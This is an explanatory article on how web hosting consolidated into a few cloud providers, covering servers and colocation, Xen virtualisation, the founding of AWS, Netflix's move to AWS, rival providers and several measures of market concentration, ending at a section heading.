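# How internet infrastructure consolidated into a few cloud providers

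## Servers, data centres and what a cloud provider rents out

Cloud computing is the renting of computers, storage and networking over the internet, usually billed by use, from companies called cloud providers. The three largest, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, receive about three-fifths of world spending on cloud infrastructure. People in the industry call them hyperscalers because of the size of their data-centre fleets. Most organisations with websites or other online services once ran them on their own machines, but many now own no servers.

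Renting from the same few companies brings these organisations both benefits and risks. The British competition authority's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) found that larger providers have lower average costs and that less than 1% of customers switch provider in a year. A fault at one of these companies can take thousands of its customers offline at once. The same companies now rent out much of the computing behind artificial intelligence, so the benefits and risks extend beyond websites and banks to AI models.

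### What a server does

A server is a computer that stores a website or an application and sends it to other computers when they request it. Suppose a customer types the name of a small online teapot shop into a browser. Data on the internet travels to numerical addresses, such as 192.0.2.172, so the browser first looks up the shop's address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. It then sends a request to the server at that address. The server replies with a short code for success, followed by the page's files, split into small chunks called packets. The browser reassembles the files and displays the page. MDN's *How the web works*, a beginner's guide on a documentation site for web developers, compares the DNS step to looking up a shop's address before setting out. If the DNS entry is wrong or missing, customers cannot reach the shop, even if its server is running normally.

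The teapot shop needs more than stored pages. A page that is the same for everybody can be sent as a file, but prices and stock change, and the protocol that carries web pages retains nothing from one request to the next, so it can't keep track of a customer's basket on its own. MDN's *What is a web server?* describes two more pieces of software that dynamic sites add for this: an application server, which puts each page together when it is requested, and a database, which in this case holds the products and orders. All of it can run on one machine. Losing the database would be worse for the owner than losing a web page, which can be replaced in an afternoon, because the orders would be lost too.

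Pages load more slowly over long distances, and a rush of visitors can overwhelm a single server. A content delivery network, such as Cloudflare's, helps with both problems by keeping copies of a site's pages and pictures in many cities and answering each visitor from a nearby one. DNS directs visitors to the network, which forwards to the shop's own server only the requests it can't answer from its copies, such as an order for a teapot. AWS runs a content delivery network called CloudFront from more than 750 locations. A different company may host the shop's server, but the shop's visitors still arrive through the network.

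### Three ways of having a server before 2006

Before Amazon began renting out computing by the hour in 2006, the owner of the teapot shop could keep a server in the office, put their own server in someone else's data centre, or rent one from a hosting company.

In the blog post *New Server at Peer 1 Network* (Joel on Software, 2003), Joel Spolsky, a co-founder of the small New York firm Fog Creek Software, described moving his website from the office to a data centre. The office server coped well with about 100,000 hits a day, and nearer 500,000 when a new article came out. But the office's internet line, which carried 1.5 megabits a second and cost just over $1,000 a month, often failed for short periods, and twice in a year for a day or more. Fog Creek bought the line from Savvis, which got the local stretch from Worldcom, which was reselling a Verizon line, so a repair request had to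 pass through three companies.

Spolsky turned to colocation, which means paying for shelf space in a data centre and putting one's own computer there. A data centre is a building, or part of one, fitted out for servers. It has fast and usually duplicated internet connections, strong air conditioning, a generator, and batteries that supply power for the few minutes the generator takes to start. Spolsky asked roughly eight companies for prices. The plainer ones quoted $400 or $500 a month and the fancier ones $1,000 to $1,500, but Peer 1 Network offered to host the site for free because it liked the site. Spolsky had a new Dell server delivered to Peer 1's building in New York and went there to install Windows and set the machine up. After that he could run it remotely, but he still owned the machine and had to replace any part that broke.

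A company could rent a dedicated server instead of putting its own in a data centre. According to *dedicated server hosting*, a post to a web developers' mailing list (Kaufman, 2005), the hosting company owns the rented machine, so it has to repair it and pay for new drives. Renting costs more, but many customers think it worth the money because they never face a surprise bill for a drive or a night-time trip to the data centre. Some hosting companies offered managed hosting, in which, according to Rackspace's *The Hosting Spectrum*, the provider also looks after the operating system and database software, while the customer's staff look after their own applications.

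Rackspace, based in Texas, was the largest hosting company in the world by revenue in 2007. In its *Form S-1* (2008), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, Rackspace reported 2007 revenue of $362 million, over 29,000 business customers and more than 36,000 servers. It argued, correctly, that colocation leaves the customer to buy the equipment and employ the experts, though Rackspace was selling the alternative. It also warned investors that its physical infrastructure was concentrated in very few facilities, so many customers already depended on a handful of buildings before most of them had heard of the cloud. Rackspace had just credited customers with $3.4 million after an outage at its data centre in Grapevine, Texas.

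"On-premises" is the industry's word for servers that an organisation owns or controls itself. The word is a little misleading, because it covers servers in rented data-centre space, which may be in another city, as well as those in the office.

### Dividing one server among many customers

A teapot shop uses a small fraction of what a modern server can do. A provider can put several customers on one machine, but sharing a single operating system works badly. In *Xen and the Art of Virtualization*, Barham, Dragovic and colleagues (2003) pointed out that one customer's heavy use slows down everybody else, and that the settings of supposedly separate programs interfere with each other. They used virtual machines instead, which are simulated computers that each have their own operating system and run side by side on the same physical server. They wrote their software, Xen, at the University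 of Cambridge and designed it to run up to 100 virtual machines on one server.

The hard part is keeping the customers apart. Barham and colleagues wrote Xen for processors with four levels of privilege, numbered 0 to 3. An operating system normally runs at level 0, where it has full control of the memory and the hardware, and ordinary programs run at level 3. Xen runs at level 0 instead and moves each customer's operating system to level 1, where it can't directly change the tables that determine which memory it uses. It has to submit each change to Xen, which checks that the memory belongs to that virtual machine before allowing the change. A customer therefore can't access another's memory, even with full control of their own virtual machine.

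An operating system needs some rewriting to run on Xen. For Linux, this came to about 3,000 lines, or 1.36% of the relevant code. With those changes, a system running on Xen lost at most a few percent of its speed compared with one that had the hardware to itself. Barham and colleagues already expected each virtual machine to pay in some way for what it used. Xen gave them most of the technical basis for a rental business, since a provider could use it to create a new virtual server by running a program instead of installing a physical machine.

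### Infrastructure, platform and software services

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the standard definition and lists five characteristics. Customers can get capacity without speaking to anyone at the provider. They reach it over the network. The provider shares a pool of machines among many customers, who generally do not know which machine they are on. Capacity can grow and shrink quickly. The provider meters what each customer uses. The teapot shop can rent six virtual machines for the Christmas rush and go back to one in January, which was hard to do with a hosting company and impossible with its own server in a data-centre cage.

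Mell and Grance also distinguish three levels of rental by how much the customer still controls.

With **infrastructure services**, the shop rents bare virtual machines and storage. The shop's owner picks an operating system, installs the web server, the database and the shop's own program, and keeps all of it up to date. This is close to renting a dedicated server, except that the machine is virtual and the owner can stop renting it within hours.

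With **platform services**, the owner hands over only the shop's program, and the provider runs everything underneath it. The provider also runs the database that stores the shop's orders, and its engineers handle updates and failed disks. The program has to use languages and tools that the provider supports. Some of these exist only at that provider, so a shop that uses them has to rewrite part of its program to move elsewhere.

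With **software services**, the owner signs up for a finished shop application instead of supplying a program, types in the teapots and their prices through a browser, and can change little beyond the settings. Email that runs in a browser is the most familiar example.

| Arrangement | Building and power | Physical server | Operating system | Database software | Shop program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
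| Machine in the office | Shop | Shop | Shop | Shop | Shop |
| Colocation | Provider | Shop | Shop | Shop | Shop |
| Rented dedicated server | Provider | Provider | Shop | Shop | Shop |
| Infrastructure service | Provider | Provider | Shop | Shop | Shop |
| Platform service | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider | Shop |
| Software service | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |

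The table shows who looks after each layer. One level can also be built on another. The firm that sells the finished shop application may itself rent infrastructure from AWS or Microsoft, and the teapot seller may not know this.

### Regions, availability zones and the control plane

Cloud providers group their data centres into regions, which are geographic areas such as AWS's us-east-1 in Northern Virginia. Each AWS region contains at least three availability zones, and each zone is one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections. AWS now has 39 regions and 124 zones. Microsoft and Google also divide their clouds into regions and zones, under their own rules.

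According to AWS's *Availability Zones*, the zones lie up to about 100 kilometres apart, far enough that one disaster should not reach two of them. They are still close enough for a database to write each order in two zones before confirming it, with a delay of less than ten milliseconds. Zones do not share generators or cooling equipment, and they are designed to have independent electricity substations. AWS also installs software updates in different zones at different times, so that a bad update does not affect them all at once.

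This is why AWS advises customers to use more than one zone. The teapot shop runs one virtual machine in each of two zones and keeps a copy of the database in both. If one zone fails, the machine in the other can take over its requests, provided the owner has built the shop to do this, as AWS's *Regions and Zones* explains. Suppose, for illustration, that each zone is out of action for one hour in every thousand, or nearly nine hours a year. If the failures are independent, both zones are out together for one hour in a million, or about half a minute a year.

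A second zone doesn't help the shop when a single cause disables both. AWS tells customers that a fire, a tornado or a flood would affect only one zone, because the zones are physically separate. The hazards it lists are accidents, failed utilities and natural disasters. AWS does not automatically copy a customer's data to another region, so a shop that uses two zones in Virginia still depends on the Virginia region.

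Zones protect against the loss of buildings, but cloud services also depend on the control plane, the software that directs the whole operation. When the shop's owner orders a new virtual machine, the control plane finds a physical server with room, connects the machine to the network, prepares a disk, issues credentials and applies the security rules. The data plane does the machine's actual work, such as serving pages and saving orders. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* describes the control plane as more complicated than the data plane, with more moving parts, and therefore more likely to fail.

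AWS designs its services so that a broken control plane does not stop machines that are already running. AWS calls this "static stability" in a page of the same name, *Static stability*. A virtual machine that has started keeps running and can even restart without the control plane, but its owner may not be able to start a new one during the failure. A shop that plans to order a replacement machine after losing a zone is therefore relying on the control plane at what may be the worst time, so AWS recommends having the spare capacity running beforehand. With two zones, each must be able to carry the whole shop alone, so the owner pays for twice the capacity the shop needs. With three zones, each needs to carry only half the shop, so the owner pays for one and a half times the capacity.

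## Amazon Web Services and the move from owned to rented servers

Amazon, which started as an online shop, began renting out storage in March 2006 with the Simple Storage Service (S3) and servers that August with the Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2). Microsoft and Google did not rent out bare virtual machines until 2012, and by then AWS had signed up thousands of start-ups and one very large customer, Netflix.

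### Amazon's trouble with its own servers

In 2003 software projects at Amazon were taking too long, and Andy Jassy, then technical adviser to Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, had to find out why. Jassy later explained at Harvard that engineers were spending months building storage, databases and computing from scratch (GeekWire, 2026). At a meeting that summer, someone remarked that Amazon was fairly good at this kind of work, so if Amazon found it hard, other companies probably did too.

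Benjamin Black, who ran a website engineering team at Amazon, and his colleague Chris Pinkham wanted to separate applications from the machines underneath, so that the company could add machines with less work. Black recalled in Network World's *The myth about how Amazon's Web service started just won't die* that he realised Amazon could also sell this infrastructure. The two wrote up the idea and Bezos approved it. Pinkham wanted to move back to South Africa, so he set up an office in Cape Town, where a small team built EC2 largely independently of Seattle.

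People who were there still disagree about who deserves credit for AWS. Some former employees told GeekWire that Amazon had tidied up the story over the years in ways that suit its current leaders. Jassy gave Brad Stone's book about Amazon, *The Everything Store*, a one-star review and disputed its account of AWS. Amazon could not find Jassy's original six-page proposal from September 2003. Other veterans date AWS from July 2002, when Amazon first let outside developers use its product catalogue in their own programs. Tens of thousands signed up within months, and a growing number asked for storage and computing too.

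Storage was one of the shop's worst problems. According to *Happy 15th Birthday Amazon S3* (2021), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's technology chief, Werner Vogels, most of the shop's data in 2005 consisted of files such as product pictures and videos. These suit an object store, which keeps each file whole and finds it by a unique key. Object stores already existed, but none could grow as large as Amazon wanted. Bezos also told the engineers that staff should touch a server only twice, once to install it and once, years later, to remove it. Machines would break in between, so the software had to keep working without them.

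### The story about spare Christmas capacity

The popular story that Amazon bought servers for the Christmas rush and rented them out for the rest of the year has an obvious difficulty, because Amazon would have had to take the servers back every December, when many of its customers needed them most. Xconomy's *Amazon's Top Techie, Werner Vogels* (2010) told the story that way, and it sounds plausible because a shop needs far more computing in December than in March.

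Some customers did worry about this. *CeBIT 2010* (Kobie, 2010) reports that Vogels complained at the trade fair that people expected the foundations of their business to disappear at Christmas, and said it was "simply not true" that Amazon was only selling off excess capacity. In a statement that Willison (2011) copied onto his blog, Vogels added that AWS would have used up the shop's excess capacity within two months of its launch. Jeff Barr, who promoted AWS to developers, had already denied the story for S3, according to *Amazon S3 was not built on spare capacity* (2008). Black called the story "totally false" and said that Amazon had built every part of AWS for AWS.

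Vogels and Barr had a commercial reason to deny that EC2 ran on Amazon's surplus machines, since customers might not want to depend on another company's spare capacity. Black had left Amazon by the time he spoke, which makes him a better witness. An incident in the Cape Town office is even better evidence. Dave Brown, who joined the EC2 team in August 2007, remembers that the service was once running out of machines. The team's leader, Peter DeSantis, told the engineers to shut down the computers they were using for testing, which kept EC2 going for a few days until new racks arrived. That would not have been necessary if EC2 had been drawing on a large surplus from Amazon's retail business.

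The story is partly true. Amazon required a single S3 system to serve both its own websites and outside developers, so customers did share machines with Amazon's online store. But Amazon designed the system for both from the beginning.

### Ten cents an hour

Amazon launched S3 on 14 March 2006. It charged 15 cents a month for each gigabyte stored and 20 cents for each gigabyte transferred, with no minimum fee, according to Amazon's *S3 Provides Application Programming Interface for Highly Scalable Reliable, Low-Latency Storage* (2006). One of the first customers was Stardust@Home, a University of California, Berkeley project that was asking 100,000 volunteers to look for comet dust in 60 million images. The search would last only a few months, so the scientists had little reason to buy storage they wouldn't need afterward. eWeek's *Amazons Banks Rise with Online Storage Content* (2006) reported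 that S3 held more than 800 million objects by August. By the time of Vogels's talk in 2010, it held 100 billion.

EC2 followed in August at 10 cents an hour. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Beta*, the customer got a virtual machine equivalent to a server with a 1.7 GHz Xeon processor, 1.75 gigabytes of memory and 160 gigabytes of disk. Amazon used Xen, the Cambridge software, to divide its physical servers into these virtual machines. A customer sent Amazon a copy of a prepared Linux disk, asked for a server and had it online within minutes. Boutelle (2006) calculated in *Utility Computing is here* that running one machine all month cost $72, plus bandwidth. Three years earlier, even the plainer data centres had quoted Joel Spolsky more than five times as much just to house his own server.

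Hosting companies already rented out servers, but Amazon let customers rent them by the hour, with no contract or minimum. Before this, a company had to guess how much hardware it would need and pay for it in advance. A high guess left machines idle, while a site without enough hardware went down when it became popular. One early user needed 15 to 20 machines for a couple of hours every few weeks to analyse brain scans. At the launch price, 20 machines for two hours cost $4.

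The same pricing let employees bypass their employers. GeekWire reports that a New York Times engineer wanted to make the paper's scanned archive searchable, but the company told him it would cost too much. He ran the job on EC2 over a weekend with a personal credit card. It cost a couple of hundred dollars, including a rerun after he got it wrong the first time.

### Fifty servers for one week a year

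A start-up that prints school yearbooks might need 50 servers for one week a year, when it processes every school's photographs at once, and hardly any for the other 51 weeks.

At the 2006 prices, the servers cost 50 × 168 hours × $0.10, or $840. The start-up also uploads 500 gigabytes of pictures to S3, keeps them for a month and sends the same amount out to the printers. That adds $75 for storage and $200 for transfer. Moving data between S3 and EC2 is free, so the total is $1,115.

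If the start-up bought servers instead, it would need 50. At an assumed price of $1,000 each and a life of five years, they would cost $50,000 at the start, or $10,000 a year, before space, electricity and repairs. Renting costs about a twelfth as much. Renting would still be cheaper at any realistic price, because one server rented for a week a year costs $16.80, or $84 over five years, and nobody could buy a useful server for $84 in 2006. However, Amazon limited each account to 20 servers during the trial period, so the start-up would have had to ask for a special arrangement.

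Owning is cheaper if the start-up is busy all year. A $1,000 server that lasts five years costs $200 a year, which would pay for 2,000 hours on EC2, or about 12 weeks of continuous use. If space, power and repairs cost another $200 a year, the break-even point rises to about 24 weeks. Renting a machine that runs day and night costs $876 a year, or $4,380 over five years.

| Use of each server | Renting, per server per year | Owning, per server per year |
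|---|---|---|
| One week | $17 | $400 |
| 24 weeks | $403 | $400 |
| All year | $876 | $400 |

The owning column includes the assumed $200 for space, power and repairs.

People who ran servers around the clock noticed this early. On a mailing list for network engineers, lyndon (2011) wrote that a couple of dozen EC2 machines had cost more than equivalent hardware at Peer 1, the company that had hosted Spolsky's site, even counting the hardware's purchase price, spread over five years. The rented machines were also less reliable, with at least one failing every two weeks since the previous June. This is one engineer's experience, but the calculations above support it on cost.

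### Netflix gives up its data centres

In August 2008 Netflix mainly rented DVDs by post. It ran on a few large Oracle database servers in its own data centre, and when one of its databases became corrupted, it could not ship DVDs for three days. Netflix (2016) gives this as the start of its move to the cloud. The company decided to spread the work over many small machines instead of relying on a few big ones, any of which could stop everything if it failed.

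Netflix could have done that in its own buildings. Adrian Cockcroft, who directed the design of its cloud systems, told ;login:, a magazine for people who run large computer systems, that Netflix knew it needed several large data centres, but streaming was growing too fast to predict how big they should be or where to put them. It had also had a painful time moving from one data centre to a pair of small ones. Netflix upgraded its own capacity while it investigated renting, and soon settled on AWS as the largest cloud. Cockcroft told International Business Times that Netflix needed to be "a small-ish fish in a big AWS pond" instead of building its own pond.

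Netflix's choice of Amazon looked odd at the time, because Amazon was also a rival in video. Dempsey, a library technologist, highlighted an April 2010 New York Times report in which Netflix's vice president of engineering said the company would rather use its inventiveness to help people find films than to build ever larger data centres.

Netflix moved the least risky work first. In 2009 it tried AWS on jobs that customers never saw, such as converting films into streaming formats and analysing logs. In early 2010 it began moving the parts of the service that customers used, starting with those that depended on the fewest other systems, and kept copies of the data both in AWS and in its own data centres. In 2011 it began making the AWS copy the master copy. All the customer-facing services had moved before 2015. Billing and the most sensitive customer and employee data moved last, and Netflix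 shut the last data centre used by its streaming service in early January 2016.

Netflix took seven years to move to AWS and rebuilt nearly all of its systems in the process. It says that moving them unchanged would have been easiest but would have carried over the old problems. It split one large program into hundreds of small ones, which separate teams could change without waiting for each other. It replaced its central relational database with databases that spread copies of the data across many machines. It also regularly tested how its systems handled failure, using a set of tools known as the Simian Army that deliberately broke parts of the live service. One year into the rewriting, a Netflix vice president quoted in Miller's *How Netflix Retooled for the Cloud* (2010) called it "a Herculean effort".

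Netflix reports that its service became more reliable and came close to its target of 99.99% availability, which allows less than an hour of failure a year. It also says the cost of each stream fell to a fraction of what it had been in the data centre, although cost was not the main reason for moving. The move may not explain all of this fall, because viewing grew about a thousandfold over the same eight years and Netflix rewrote its software, and both would have lowered the cost of a stream in its own buildings too. The argument about speed is stronger, because Netflix says it could not have installed servers fast enough.

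#### What Netflix kept for itself

Netflix has never used Amazon to send its video to viewers, and at first paid commercial content delivery networks to do this. In 2012, when its customers were watching nearly a billion hours a month, Netflix announced its own network, Open Connect, and said it was now large enough for this to be economical. Open Connect carried about 5% of Netflix's data at the time. By 2018 it carried all of Netflix's video, according to APNIC's *Netflix content distribution through Open Connect* (2018). Netflix gives internet service providers free machines that store the films.

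When someone presses play, AWS machines handle the account, the recommendations and the choice of what to send, and Netflix's own machines send the video. The yearbook calculations would suggest roughly this division. The video traffic is enormous, fairly predictable and all of one kind, so it is worth buying special equipment for. Netflix's other computing varied too much to plan for. The company still runs the vast majority of its computing on AWS and could not easily move it to another provider.

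### Microsoft and Google arrive

On the day Amazon launched S3, ADTmag's *Amazon Puts out the Storage Infrastructure Welcome Mat* (2006) mentioned reports that Google was considering a similar product. Yet Google and Microsoft both began in 2008 with platform services instead of bare virtual machines. Google opened App Engine that year, and Microsoft announced Windows Azure on 27 October at a developers' conference, where its chief software architect, Ray Ozzie, credited Bezos and Amazon for their lead. Azure became generally available in 2010.

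Many developers still wanted an ordinary server that could run their existing programs, rather than a platform, and they went to Amazon for it. GeekWire suggests that older technology companies were slow to respond partly because pay-as-you-go prices threatened their income from software licences. Google introduced bare virtual machines, called Compute Engine, in 2012. Microsoft began testing its own in June 2012 and released them fully on 16 April 2013.

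| | Platform service | Bare virtual machines |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | | EC2, August 2006 |
| Google | App Engine, 2008 | Compute Engine, 2012 |
| Microsoft | Windows Azure, announced 2008, generally available 2010 | Trial from June 2012, full launch April 2013 |

Unlike Amazon, Microsoft had long-standing relationships with nearly every large business. Those businesses already ran Windows, the SQL Server database and the document system SharePoint on their own machines. Microsoft's *Announcing Infrastructure Services GA and New Price Commitment* promised that they would not have to "rip and replace" any of it. They could keep some servers on-premises and connect them to rented ones. Microsoft (2013) added machines with more memory to suit SharePoint and SQL Server, and told customers that they could move applications to the cloud unchanged. Netflix had rejected this method, but an insurance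 company with hundreds of old internal programs can't spend seven years rewriting them. Microsoft's terms for licensing this software for use in other companies' clouds later drew the attention of competition authorities.

Microsoft also promised to match AWS's prices for computing, storage and bandwidth, starting with cuts of 21–33%. According to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft Takes on AWS with Azure IaaS, Price Match* (2013), 200,000 businesses were already using Azure.

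Google had few such customers. Its strength was engineering, since it had run search on huge numbers of cheap machines for years. One of its methods, MapReduce, splits a large job into pieces, runs them on many computers and combines the results. Google had described the method publicly, and other programmers wrote a free version called Hadoop. Amazon recommended Hadoop in the post that launched EC2, and Netflix used it to analyse its logs on AWS. People were therefore running Google's method on Amazon's computers six years before Google began renting out servers.

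### Why other companies gave up

Several large companies tried to follow Amazon. Rackspace, the biggest hosting company of 2007, launched a rival to AWS in April 2013, the same week as Microsoft. It ran on OpenStack, free software that any provider could use to run a cloud. The server maker HP also built a public cloud on OpenStack, and the telephone company Verizon opened a public cloud too. HP closed its public cloud in January 2016, and Verizon closed its own a few months later. Rackspace survived by selling support, from 2015, to companies that rented their servers from Microsoft or Amazon.

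Price was probably the main reason. Amazon kept cutting its prices, and Microsoft had committed to matching the cuts, so a newcomer had to match both companies with a much smaller fleet, which cost more per server. Fortune (2016) cited an estimate by the research firm Gartner that in 2015 AWS ran ten times the capacity of its next 14 competitors combined. An earlier Gartner estimate had put the figure at five times. OpenStack saved a provider from writing its own software, but it did little to help with price, because any competitor could use it too and it did not make the buildings or machines cheaper.

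In April 2015, Amazon published separate results for AWS for the first time, showing that it could afford the service's low prices. Revenue was running at about $6 billion a year and growing by 50%. AWS had made more than $250 million in profit in a single quarter, an operating margin of about 17%, compared with 2–3% in ordinary retail. Until then, rivals might have hoped that Amazon was losing money on AWS and would eventually have to raise its prices. Dave Schappell, an early AWS product leader, had assumed for years that it was losing billions.

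Microsoft and Google paid for years of building with profits from their other businesses and stayed in the cloud market. HP and Verizon chose to invest in their other businesses instead.

Some AWS customers were uneasy about its success. A financial services executive described AWS to Fortune as "a benevolent dictator" and worried about what would happen if it stopped being benevolent. Others said they rented Amazon's basic servers and storage in huge quantities but avoided its database services, because they did not want to be tied to Amazon as many of them had been to Oracle, Microsoft or IBM.

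## How concentrated hosting is, by four measures

Amazon, Microsoft and Google received 61% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. In February of that year, however, only about 20% of the internet addresses behind the million most popular websites led to their networks. Another 40% led to Cloudflare, which receives very little of the world's cloud spending. The results differ because one measure counts money and the other counts addresses. Two further measures, which count all computing work and the sites that would become unreachable if one company failed, also give different results.

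### Share of spending

Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimates every quarter how much customers pay cloud providers. Its estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was $167.7 billion, 55% more than a year before, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). The estimate covers infrastructure services, platform services and hosted private cloud, in which a provider runs cloud equipment for a single customer. It excludes software services such as email, and what organisations spend on their own servers.

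The table combines that estimate with earlier ones from Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that's accelerating* (2026) and CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026).

| Quarter | World spending | AWS | Microsoft | Google | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2023 | $68bn | | | | 61% |
| Q3 2024 | about $84bn | | | | 62% |
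| Q3 2025 | $107bn | 29% | 20% | 13% | 63% |
| Q1 2026 | $129bn | 28% | 21% | 14% | 63% |
| Q2 2026 | $143bn | 28% | 20% | 15% | 63% |
| Q3 2026 | $168bn | 26% | 19% | 16% | 61% |

The 2025 shares add up to 62% instead of 63% because of rounding.

The combined share of the three largest providers has hardly moved in three years, although spending has grown about two and a half times. AWS's share fell from a little over 32% in 2021 to 26%. In the last year of that period, its sales rose by 39% but the market grew by 55%, which took its share from 29% to 26%. Google doubled its sales and gained the share that AWS lost. The three providers' combined share slipped in the autumn of 2026 because newer companies that rent out AI computing grew even faster. The next-largest companies are still much smaller. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) lists Oracle and Alibaba with 4% each, SpaceX with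 3%, and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce with 2% each.

Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* puts the same three companies' share higher, at 67%, but only of public cloud, meaning infrastructure and platform services that many customers share. CRN mistakenly reported 67% as their share of the whole market, though the three shares it listed add up to 63%. Their share of the whole market is lower because they are weaker in hosted private cloud. If public cloud made up 90% of the market, for example, the three would collect 67% of that 90%, or about 60 of every 100 dollars spent on cloud. They collect 63 in all, so only about 3 of the 10 dollars spent on hosted private cloud would go to them.

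Other research firms get different numbers. For the third quarter of 2025, Omdia estimated the market at $102.6 billion, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *cloud market grows 25 per cent as enterprises move beyond ai pilots* (2025), while Synergy estimated it at $106.9 billion. Omdia gave Google 11%, and Synergy gave it 13%. Gartner put AWS at around 37% in 2025, according to ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high* (2026). Gartner's yearly estimates usually cover only infrastructure services, AWS's strongest business, which probably explains most of the difference.

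The firms also have to judge which of the providers' reported revenue to count. Synergy puts Google's share at 16% for the third quarter of 2026. The $30.7 billion of cloud revenue that Google reported would be 18% of Synergy's total, but it includes sales of AI chips to other data-centre operators, which are not cloud services.

A provider's share of spending is a poor guide to how many organisations depend on it. About a third of spending now goes on AI services, and one AI company can easily spend more than thousands of small shops combined.

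### Share of all computing work

Roy Illsley, an analyst at Omdia, estimated that cloud and on-premises machines each ran 36% of the world's workloads in 2025, according to TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3*. A workload is a program or group of programs that does one job, such as a payroll system or a shop's database. The other 28% fell into neither group and presumably included workloads at ordinary hosting companies.

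If the three largest providers' share of cloud workloads matched their share of cloud spending, they would have run about 23% of all workloads (36% × 63%). This estimate is rough because workloads have no standard size, and customers may pay the three more or less per workload than they pay other providers.

Still, nearly two-thirds of the world's computing jobs were outside the cloud in 2025, nearly twenty years after EC2 opened. A failure at all three companies at once would leave most of them running, but some would be of little use. For example, a shop's stock system may still run in the back office while the website that takes the orders is down.

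### Where websites are served from

Anyone can look up a website's address in DNS and see whose network it belongs to, so researchers can count the websites on each network without relying on what companies report. *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (Akiwate, Habib and colleagues, 2024) covers the 10,000 most popular sites in each of 150 countries, based on Chrome visit data, with lookups made from Stanford University in May 2023. The final version, *Formalizing Dependence of Web Infrastructure* (Habib, Ruth and colleagues, 2025), adds a second round of lookups from May 2025.

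Earlier studies had mostly reported the share of the top five or ten providers, which can mislead because it doesn't show how that share is divided. In both Azerbaijan and Hong Kong, the top five providers serve 59% of popular sites. But in Azerbaijan the largest provider has 42% and the second largest 5%, while in Hong Kong they have 33% and 12%. Most people would call Azerbaijan more concentrated.

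The Stanford researchers set four requirements for a better measure of concentration. It should reflect both the number of providers and how sites are spread among them. It should work when there are a few giants and a long tail of tiny firms. It should also allow fair comparisons between countries, regardless of who the providers are, and match what people intuitively mean by concentration.

#### The formula on ten websites

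The researchers measure how far the real web is from an imaginary one in which every site has its own provider. For example, a town might have ten shop websites, with one provider serving five of them, another serving three, and two more serving one each. A site's distance is the number of other sites that share its provider, divided by the number of sites in the town. Each of the five sites at the largest provider has a distance of 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4, which makes 2.0 in all. The three sites at the second provider have a distance of 0.2 each, or 0.6 in all, and the other two have a distance of zero. The total is 2.6, and dividing by ten sites gives a score of 0.26.

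A shorter formula gives the same answer. If C is the number of sites and a₁, a₂ and so on are the numbers at each provider, the score S is

S = (a₁/C)² + (a₂/C)² + … − 1/C

| Sites at each provider | Sum of squared shares | Minus 1/C | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 each at ten providers | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4, 4, 1, 1 | 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 5, 3, 1, 1 | 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
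| 10 at one provider | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The two largest providers together serve eight sites in each of the two middle rows, so a top-two ranking would not distinguish the rows. The score is higher where one provider is clearly ahead because squaring gives larger shares much more weight. A provider with 60% of sites adds 0.36 to the score, while one with 6% adds 0.0036.

With 10,000 sites, the last term is only 0.0001. The rest of the formula is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which American competition authorities have long used to judge mergers. They call a market competitive if its index is below 0.10, moderately concentrated from 0.10 to 0.18, and highly concentrated above 0.18. The researchers do not set their own threshold for websites.

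#### Cloudflare, Amazon and local hosts

Thailand had the highest score, 0.35, because Cloudflare served 60% of its popular sites. Iran had the lowest, 0.04, and its largest provider served 14%. The United States was the median country at 0.136. Squaring and adding the cloud spending shares for the third quarter of 2026 gives nearly the same score, about 0.135, even though Amazon receives the most spending and Cloudflare serves the most American websites.

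Cloudflare was the largest provider in every country except Japan, where Amazon was. The correlation between a country's score and the two companies' combined share was 0.90. Google, Microsoft, Akamai and three others of similar size had little effect on the scores. Together they served between 11% and 41% of sites, but none became dominant anywhere. The number of providers had little effect either. Thailand had 328, Iran 444 and the United States 834.

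Local companies usually make hosting less concentrated. Regional providers of all sizes served 68% of popular sites in Iran and only 12% in Trinidad and Tobago. Europe had an average concentration score of 0.10, against 0.24 in Southeast Asia, and most of Europe outside the north relied mainly on European providers. In a few countries, one local firm is nearly as big as Cloudflare. SuperHosting.BG served 22% of Bulgaria's popular sites, far more than Google or Microsoft.

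A country with a low score can still depend on foreign companies. Turkmenistan had the second-lowest score of the 150, but Russian companies served a third of its popular sites and its own companies only 4%. French providers served 21% of the popular sites in Burkina Faso, a former French colony. African countries on average got 3% of their popular sites from companies based at home. American companies had the largest share everywhere except in Iran, Czechia, Russia, Hungary and Belarus.

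By May 2025, Cloudflare's share had risen by an average of 3.8 percentage points and had fallen in only four countries. In Brazil it rose from 36% to 46%, which raised the country's score from 0.14 to 0.24. Overall reliance on American providers did not rise much, and it fell in 56 countries. In Russia, which faced sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine, the share of popular sites served by Russian companies rose from 50% to 56%.

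A more recent count gives Cloudflare an even larger lead. *Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026), a study of how often websites turn away automated visitors, looked up the million most popular sites in February 2026. Of the addresses that could be matched to an owner, Cloudflare had 40.0%, Amazon 16.9%, the delivery network Fastly 2.3%, Google 2.0% and Microsoft 1.4%. A site with four addresses counts four times in these shares. Among the thousand most popular sites, Amazon was well ahead, with 32% to Cloudflare's 14.5%. Gundelach and colleagues think that smaller sites choose Cloudflare for its free and cheap plans. This would also explain why Cloudflare earns such a small share of the revenue despite serving so much of the web.

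#### A delivery network is not a host

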